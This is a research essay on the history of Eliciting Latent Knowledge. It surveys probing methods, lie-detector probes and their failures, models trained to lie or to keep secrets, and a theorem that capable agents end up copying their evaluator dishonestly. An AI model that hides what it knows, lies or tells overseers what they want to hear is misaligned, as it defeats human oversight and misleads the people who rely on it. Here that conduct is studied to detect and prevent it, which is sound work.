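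Examining a model's internals is thus not always the best way to learn what it is hiding. Still, these secrets were easy to put into words, and the models had mainly learned not to say them. The vault's predictor might represent tampering as a pattern across many variables that has no connection to language, in which case asking it to complete a sentence would not reveal the tampering.

A model trained to keep a secret may also differ from one that became dishonest in some other way. Casademunt and Cywiński (2026) raise this concern in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, and study Chinese models that give false or misleading answers because of censorship. When asked to judge its own answers, a censored model detected falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Linear probes trained on unrelated data were an alternative that needed less compute.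 The researchers had not planted the knowledge they were trying to elicit, but people already knew it.

### A task that models do better than people

One experiment used a task at which a model outperforms its human judges. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave a model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which one the man wrote. Five human annotators answered correctly about 60% of the time.

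Burns was one of the researchers, and their method is a successor to CCS that looks at a model's predictions instead of its activations. It searches for a set of labels that maximises

α × Σ log P(yᵢ | all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

yᵢ is the label on one example, and α sets the weight on predictability. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, as it could if the labels all expressed one concept it understood. Contradictions include marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that improves the score and some others at random. The researchers then train the model on the labels it has produced.

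This method was right about 80% of the time on the blog posts, the same as training on the correct answers. It also did much better than CCS on three other tasks, including checking mathematical solutions (77% against 67%) and common misconceptions (91% against 63%). The researchers could check the model's answers about the blogs because the bloggers had stated their own gender, but an employer who relied on the annotators could not have done so.

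Wen and colleagues also built a task they expected the method to fail. They preferred any poem that mentioned the sun, without telling the model, and the method did no better than guessing. The method finds a concept that is already prominent in the model, and Farquhar's group had found that CCS depends on prominent features in the same way.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how often this dependence causes problems. They compared CCS, several ways of prompting a model and probes trained on easy labelled examples, but not the full method of Wen and his co-authors. Each mathematical problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the prompt mentioned at random that a character agreed with one of them, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation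 usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Someone's agreement therefore seems particularly distracting.

The researchers took statements by politicians and others from a fact-checking site and asked whether each was factually correct. Except for the one that combined the results of many probes, every kind of method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

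They also mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. The methods were about as confident on the value judgements as on the mathematics. This is a problem for Burns's proposed test, which relied on the feature for human opinion giving about 50% where people have no opinion. A probe that gives confident answers to questions without an answer would not give 50% there.

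### Lie detectors in 2026

Much recent work trains probes to detect lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly judged a statement it otherwise gets right. This is a sensible way to make training data, but it requires someone to already know the right answer.

In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that raised them on 1%. The runs came from Google's Gemini, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts. The probe therefore shows what GLM could detect in the text. It may be a useful monitor, but it gives no direct evidence about what Gemini knew.

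Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separate belief from truth more clearly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three language models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and people reviewed the resulting 8,916 answers. They tested whether eight existing probes would flag the falsehoods or classify whatever the character believed as true. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. If all the false answers came from the conspiracy theorist and all the true ones from somebody else, a probe could do well by detecting which character was speaking.

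In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed and confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Detectors that used activations or the probabilities of output words had worked better on more capable models when those models lied on instruction, but all of these detectors did much worse on the 13 trained models. An AI judge that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 82%, but it had an advantage because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that existing detectors cannot support confident statements about what a model believes.

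### Which of the four claims have experiments tested?

In all of these studies the researchers had some source for the right answers, even when the method or the judges did not.

| Study | Who or what lacked the answers | How the researchers knew them |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Methods without labels | Existing labelled texts |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | Probes tested on new statements | Existing labelled statements |
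| Mallen and colleagues | Probes tested on harder questions | Arithmetic and existing datasets |
| Cywiński and colleagues | The auditor model | They had chosen the secrets |
| Wen and colleagues, on blogs | Five human annotators | The bloggers' own statements |
| Casademunt and Cywiński | Users of the censored models | Facts known outside the models |
| Canavan and colleagues | Methods without labels for the task | Existing labels, which they withheld |
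| von Klinski and colleagues | The probes | Human review of the answers |
| Cooney | The lie detectors | Training the beliefs and checking them |

Demanding tests have supported ELK's first claim, that a network's internals carry information about the world. In the quirky models, probes trained on correct answers scored 0.862 on Bob's prompts, where the model gave wrong answers, and 0.867 on Alice's, so the information about the right answer was almost intact.

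Researchers have tested the second claim, that some of this information exceeds what the overseer can check, only by using stand-ins for the overseer. The five annotators are the most realistic example. Mallen and colleagues explain that a direct test is difficult because nobody could measure whether a probe was right on questions that defeat human experts. Forecasts partly solve this problem, because researchers can record a probe's output today and check it once the outcome is known. That would not help with a fact that stays hidden, such as a theft that no sensor will ever reveal.

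The evidence on the third claim, that training on human labels may teach a model to report human beliefs, is less direct than it looks. Probes trained without labels sometimes pick up a character's opinion, and probes trained with labels often fail on characters who hold false beliefs. But ELK concerns labels that fit the truth and the labeller's beliefs equally well. To test that case, researchers would need a model that represents both, a training set on which they agree and a test set on which they differ. Mallen and colleagues mention a 2023 benchmark by Fabien Roger and others that comes closer to this test. Its methods train only on cases where a proxy for an outcome is accurate, and must then report the outcome when the proxy is wrong. The vault's reporter faces a similar task when the camera has been hacked.

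No experiment could show that a method meets the fourth claim's standard, which is that it should work however the model represents what it knows, because a method that succeeds on 96 models could still fail on the next. Experiments can show that a method falls short, and several have done so for CCS. The proof about arbitrary features is closer to the ELK report's approach, since it covers every possible feature and needs no trained network. By then, probing researchers and ARC were both trying to tell knowledge from belief, but most probing researchers still judged a method by how well it did on the models they had.

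## Would probing research have reached the problem on its own?

We can't observe how probing research would have developed after 2016 without amplification and debate. Historians and sociologists of science face the same difficulty when they ask whether a discovery depended on the person who made it, and one kind of evidence they use is independent discovery. If several people found the same thing without knowing of each other's work, the discovery didn't depend on any one of them. For ELK, the equivalent evidence would be probing researchers who arrived at the problem without help from the ELK report.

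### Independent discovery as a test

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. Merton (1963) writes in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that such cases suggest a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He adds that this idea is itself an example, because many others, including Comte, Engels and Einstein, had already come upon it.

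*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a stronger proposal he had made two years earlier, in 1961, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that a discovery made only once is the kind that needs a special explanation. For example, much of Henry Cavendish's work remained unknown after his death, and other people later made the same discoveries.

Cavendish's case is close to a controlled experiment because nobody had read his papers, so they could not have influenced later work. ELK provides no comparable test, because ARC put its report online at once and later probing researchers could have read it. Merton's argument is also little help in estimating timing. An inevitable discovery may still come fifty years later, and counterfactual credit depends largely on the length of the delay.

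In his 1959 study of the conservation of energy, Thomas Kuhn warned that people who seemed to have discovered the same thing had often discovered different things. This matters for ELK because it is described in such ordinary words. Many people have asked whether a language model "knows" that a sentence is false, and some of them were asking only whether a classifier could sort true sentences from false ones. So it is safer to compare each paper with each of ELK's four claims separately.

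### Four papers about what models know

Kadavath, Conerly and others at the AI company Anthropic published the earliest of the four, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in July 2022, seven months after the ELK report. Their stated aim was honest AI, which requires models that can tell what they know from what they don't. In one experiment, they added a classifier to a language model and trained it to predict the probability that the model would answer a question correctly. The target was the share of the model's own sampled answers that were right, so 12 correct answers out of 30 would give 0.4. After training on trivia, the classifier could also partly predict which arithmetic and code questions the model could answer, though its probabilities there were often badly off.

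This classifier resembles ELK's reporter, and Kadavath and colleagues noticed an ambiguity similar to ELK's. The classifier might have learned how hard a question is for anyone rather than whether this particular model knows the answer, and the two nearly coincide. To separate them, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different texts, and found that each predicted its own knowledge somewhat better than the other's. But when they asked models whether an answer was true, they took "true" to mean what people in the wider world accept, which removes the difference between truth and human belief on which ELK depends. They also knew of the ELK report, which they cite as a subject separate from their own.

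*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) comes closest to reaching the problem independently. Azaria and Mitchell were motivated by hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things confidently. They cite CCS, but neither the ELK report nor any earlier study of probing. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a small neural network to tell true sentences from false ones using a language model's activations for five of the topics, and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer of each model, the network was right 71% of the time with Meta's OPT and 83% with LLaMA 2. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples, gave about 54%.

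Azaria and Mitchell expected to find a representation of truth because it would help a model predict text. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a model should predict that the writer will call this an old misconception. Burns had given much the same reason in his post on CCS four months before Azaria and Mitchell posted their first version on 26 April 2023. They also checked that their classifier wasn't simply memorising. It fitted 86.4% of the real training labels but only 62.5% of randomly shuffled ones. This check resembles Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which Azaria and Mitchell don't cite, so the tools and habits of probing were evidently easy to acquire.

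Their account of why a model says things it "knows" to be false is quite different from ELK's. None of their reasons involves a person who rewards the wrong answer, which is the kind of difference Kuhn warned about. One reason they give is that the model commits itself one word at a time. Having written "Pluto is the smallest", it has few ways left to finish truthfully, and GPT-4 finished by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, when it is the second largest. Another reason is that the probability of a correct answer may be split among several endings. If five correct endings have a probability of 12% each and one wrong ending has 40%, the wrong one is the most likely single choice, even though the correct ones total 60%. A third reason is that models often pick words partly at random.

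They also had overseers who could check the answers. Three people used web searches to label 245 sentences that OPT had written. The classifier's best accuracy was 64%, or 71% after the researchers adjusted its threshold, while GPT-4 got 84% by reading the same sentences. The researchers therefore had more accurate ways to find out the truth than the classifier.

### From knowing to telling, and to common belief

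In June 2023, *Inference-Time Intervention*, by Kenneth Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard, measured the gap between a model's latent knowledge and its answers, and tried to close it. (Belinda Li, who led the study of beakers and chests, is a different researcher.) The group trained linear probes on LLaMA's attention heads, the small parallel parts of each layer. The probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, though part of that gap may exist only because judging a proposed answer is easier than writing one. The researchers then chose the heads with the most accurate probes and, while the model was writing, shifted those heads' activations in the direction from the average false answer to the average true one. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, this raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

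Li and colleagues say they follow CCS in eliciting latent knowledge from activations, and they do not cite the ELK report. They come closer to ELK's third claim than Azaria and Mitchell do. They contrast their method with training on human ratings, which they say rewards a model for pleasing an annotator, so some form of deception could be its best strategy. As an example, they cite experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Their 817 test questions are also ones that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions, but the labels come from people who consulted trusted sources, so someone still had the right answers.

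The last of the four papers, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), cites the ELK report in the sentence that states its question of how to determine whether a model believes a statement. Marks and Tegmark used simple statements about cities, translations and numbers. In the largest model they tested, with 70 billion parameters, the same direction separated true from false statements about which number is larger and about which is smaller. In a model with 13 billion parameters, the directions for these two kinds of statement were opposite. The larger model seemed to have a more general representation of truth.

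Marks and Tegmark also tested whether models use this representation. They subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, and added the resulting direction to the activations for a false statement about a Spanish word. A score of 0 means the model still labels the statement false as confidently as before, and 1 means it labels the statement true as confidently as it does a statement that is true. The smaller model scored 0.85 when the direction came from statements about cities and their negations. Directions from an ordinary probe and from CCS scored 0.33 and 0.31, although all three methods classified the statements about equally well. This is good evidence for ELK's first claim. But Marks and Tegmark say they cannot distinguish truth from features such as "commonly believed", because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements.

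The table adds the CCS paper for comparison.

| Paper | First appeared | Stated motive | Cites the ELK report? | Cites CCS? | ELK claims present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | July 2022 | Honest models that know what they know | Yes | No, it came later | 1 |
| Burns and colleagues | December 2022 | False text that raters cannot detect | Yes | It introduces CCS | 1, 2 and much of 3 |
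| Azaria and Mitchell | April 2023 | Hallucination | No | Yes, as another method | 1 |
| Li and colleagues | June 2023 | The gap between knowing and telling | No | Yes, as an example to follow | 1 and part of 3 |
| Marks and Tegmark | October 2023 | Finding out what a model believes | Yes | Yes | 1 and part of 3 |

The two papers that don't cite the report both cite CCS, which was written by people who had read the report. The paper with the fewest links to alignment research contains only the first claim.

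### Two family trees in 2025 and 2026

Later papers on truth and lying often trace their subject to Azaria and Mitchell. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) introduces the question of whether models represent factual accuracy by describing Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) cites them, CCS, and work on human lying such as *The Oxford Handbook of Lying*, but not the ELK report. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (October 2026) cites Azaria and Mitchell, CCS, and the criticism of CCS by Farquhar's group. A researcher can evidently join this line of work without reading about ELK. Yet nearly all these papers cite CCS, so ideas from ELK may reach people who have never heard of it.

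*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) gives the other origin. It credits Christiano and his co-authors with introducing ELK, describes methods for reading a model's beliefs as later work on the problem, and cites no probing study older than CCS.

Their paper proves a theorem about the human simulator. An AI answers a question about a fact, and an evaluator rewards it if the answer matches the evaluator's best guess. The AI is honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and "robustly capable" if it earns as much reward as possible in every situation under consideration. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. The engineer is always right about the training examples but would miss subtle bugs in other code.

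Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will copy the evaluator and be dishonest. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce one that copies the evaluator. They call this agent an "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be human. These results apply to training that depends only on the agent's behavior. They don't rule out methods that also examine the agent's internals, and the researchers suggest using interpretability to provide feedback.

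Two features of the proof are relevant to where ELK could have come from. First, it assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the third claim doesn't require a mismatch between their concepts. Second, it requires only an evaluator with limited knowledge, not amplification or debate. However, Friedl and his co-authors could draw on the ELK report, and a short proof is often easy to find once someone has said what to prove.

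Second, they cite economists and statisticians who had studied how to pay people for honest forecasts. Under a rule that goes back to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, a forecaster who gives a probability p pays a penalty of (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she says 0.7, her expected penalty is

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

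Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, and her penalty is the squared difference between the probability she states and the outcome, which is recorded as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 0.7 and 0.25 if she says 0.9, so she does best by being honest. This works only if somebody observes whether it rained. If the person who sets the penalty cannot see outside and always records rain, the forecaster does best by saying 1. An economist could have reached this conclusion by the same reasoning, and a literature on eliciting beliefs existed long before anyone trained a linear probe.

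### The argument that probing would have got there

By 2021, both of Merton's conditions seemed to hold for at least part of ELK. Researchers had the tools, since linear probes were five years old and anyone could download a language model and record its activations. Hallucination then gave thousands of people a practical reason to care whether a model could detect its own falsehoods. McGrath's team had already probed a chess program stronger than any person. Anyone who asks what such a program knows that grandmasters don't has arrived at ELK's second claim, and will soon find that there are no labels to train a probe on.

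The third claim could have come from the field's own standards of evidence. Probing researchers routinely ask what else a probe might have learned, then look for data that would reveal it. Marks and Tegmark, for example, considered that a probe might detect whether two things are closely associated instead of whether a statement is true. Beijing and China are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China", but only the first sentence is true. A probe that has learned association therefore fails on negated sentences, and adding them to the training data makes a probe less likely to learn it. Marks and Tegmark also considered whether their probes might be detecting only probable text. Among the negated statements about cities, the more probable ones were more often false, so a probe for probable text would do badly on them.

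The feature "commonly believed" is harder to rule out. People believe that Beijing is in China and disbelieve that it isn't, so this feature agrees with truth on both sentences. To separate the two, researchers need correctly labelled statements that most people get wrong, and lists of popular misconceptions provide some. But the next feature, "believed by whoever wrote the labels", agrees with every label in every dataset, including the one about misconceptions, so more data from the same labeller can't distinguish it from truth.

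That is ELK's third claim, and probing researchers could have reached it just by continuing to ask a question they already asked. Levinstein and Herrmann had got most of the way there by mid-2023. They knew of ELK, but their argument doesn't use it.

### The argument that it needed research on supervision

The opposing argument is that probing researchers had good reasons to stop before the last step. They wanted to know what a network represents, and undisputed labels are best for that. Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT for scientific facts that are "well known to humans", had two people check them, and threw out 48 that either person doubted. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements. These choices are sensible, but they remove the cases in which the labeller might be wrong and the model right. So the more carefully someone builds a dataset for probing, the less likely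 they are to encounter the third claim.

People who study supervision have to ask a different question: what a training signal rewards when the person providing it knows less than the model. Christiano had been asking this since his example of the plagiarised picture in 2016. The human simulator is an obvious answer. The question also leads toward the fourth claim, because a developer who cannot check a model's answers will not find out that a method has failed, and so has a reason to want one that works however the model thinks. A probing researcher who tests on labelled data, by contrast, will see the failure and can publish it.

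The record from 2022 and 2023 mostly fits this. Whenever one of the four papers in the table makes part of the third claim, it also cites work on human feedback or someone who discusses ELK. This is only weak evidence, because only Azaria and Mitchell come close to being independent, and a single group with a 20% chance of noticing the third claim would miss it 80% of the time.

Research on supervision also covers more than amplification. Li and his co-authors based their remark about pleasing annotators on experiments with ordinary human feedback. Yudkowsky's strawberry and button example requires only a person who labels things.

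### The argument from ontology identification

The remaining view is that neither line of work was necessary, because the problem was already known. Christiano and colleagues say in the introduction to their report that many researchers had called similar problems central to alignment over the previous ten years. Yudkowsky had put the first three claims on a public website by 2016. On this view, somebody would have applied the problem to networks as soon as they had models of the world worth translating.

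This is a strong argument that the problem would have existed, but a weaker one that anyone in machine learning would have worked on it. In the five years between Yudkowsky's page and the report, probing grew into a field with its own surveys, yet none of the probing studies described earlier discussed ontology identification. The person who restated it for neural networks came from amplification research. Somebody else might have done so in 2022 or 2023, when language models became famous and many more people started to worry about them, but the delay up to then suggests that a published idea can take a long time to reach readers who have a use for it.

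Ontology identification adds a difficulty beyond the evaluator's ignorance. In the theorem by Friedl and his co-authors, everybody shares the same variables, so it is at least clear what an honest answer would be. If the AI's concepts match none of ours, a method has to find the diamond in a description that may have no concept of a diamond. The demand for a method that works with any representation makes most sense given this difficulty.

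### Can anyone separate the two lines after 2021?

A sceptic may object that sorting the citations is pointless because the people involved knew one another. The acknowledgements largely support the claim that they did. Li and his co-authors thank Collin Burns and Samuel Marks. Marks and Tegmark thank Oam Patel, the second author of Li's paper. Both groups thank Max Nadeau, who helped write the 2023 benchmark on sensor tampering. Jared Kaplan, a senior member of Kadavath's team, had suggested early experiments to Burns. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* also thanks Marks, had funding from Open Philanthropy, and cites both Alain and Bengio's paper on linear probes and the ELK report.

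A missing citation is therefore poor evidence of independence. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) studies models that lie when instructed to, and cites Azaria and Mitchell and CCS but not the ELK report. Its authors almost certainly knew about ELK, though, because the project began in a training programme for alignment engineers and Alex Mallen, the first author of the quirky-models paper, advised them.

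The objection is weaker than it seems, though. Merton called the scientist who works in isolation, like Robinson Crusoe, an illusion, since even people who make the same discovery separately are responding to shared ideas and needs. If independent discovery required complete isolation, few of the cases on Ogburn and Thomas's list would qualify. It is more useful to ask what researchers could have learned from a given contact.

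Contact with alignment researchers should make a paper more likely to contain ELK's claims. If a paper contains the third claim after such contact, we learn almost nothing about what its authors would have thought alone. We learn a little more if it lacks the claim despite the contact. Azaria and Mitchell had read the CCS paper, which opens with the danger that raters cannot tell whether a text is correct. They treated CCS as a rival technique and objected that it needed questions in a special form, required training data on the same topic as the test, and improved accuracy by only about 4 points, against nearly 20 for their own method. They may have thought about the problem with raters and left it out, but their project didn't require them to address it.

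So evidence from after 2021 can count somewhat against the idea that probing leads naturally to the third claim, but hardly in favour of it.

### A verdict on each claim

The figures below are judgements, and a reasonable person could put most of them much higher or lower. They assume that nobody worked on amplification, debate or ontology identification, but that companies still trained chatbots on human ratings and researchers still trained probes. The delay is measured from December 2021.

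| Claim | Chance that probing research would have reached it by 2035 | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A network's internals carry information about the world | Certain | None |
| 2. Some of this information exceeds what the overseer can check | About 95% | One to two years |
| 3. Training on human labels may yield a report of what humans believe | About 70% | Two to five years |
| 4. A solution should work however the model represents what it knows | About 15% | Ten years or more |

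Probing researchers had established the first, general claim before ELK had a name, so amplification research cannot have made that happen sooner. It may have led researchers to probe for truth in particular a few months earlier, since CCS came out shortly before the work of Azaria and Mitchell, who had reason enough of their own to do it.

Probing research needed only better models to reach the second claim. Once language models began to outperform the people who rated them, someone with a probe would have wanted to use it on a question without a known answer. The delay would have been short because concern about hallucination was already bringing researchers and funding to the subject.

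The third claim is the hardest to judge. The argument from confounding features shows that probing researchers could have reached it with the methods they had, and sycophantic chatbots would have pushed them towards it. But their preference for undisputed labels would have made this less likely. They might well have reached a milder form of the claim and listed it among several limitations at the end of a paper, as Marks and Tegmark did even though they had read the ELK report. Someone would then have had to notice that this limitation, unlike the others, cannot be removed by collecting more data. If ontology identification counts after all, the claim was already public in 2016, and the only question is how long probing researchers would have taken to find it or think of it again.

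The fourth claim conflicts with the field's habit of judging methods by testing them on actual networks. Friedl and his co-authors reject any training method that could produce a dishonest agent, even if it usually wouldn't. Researchers who prove theorems about AI agents might have adopted such a standard without ARC, but that would not have been probing research. Amplification doesn't deserve all the credit for the fourth claim either, because Christiano's habit of looking for the worst case would have suited almost any problem he chose to work on.
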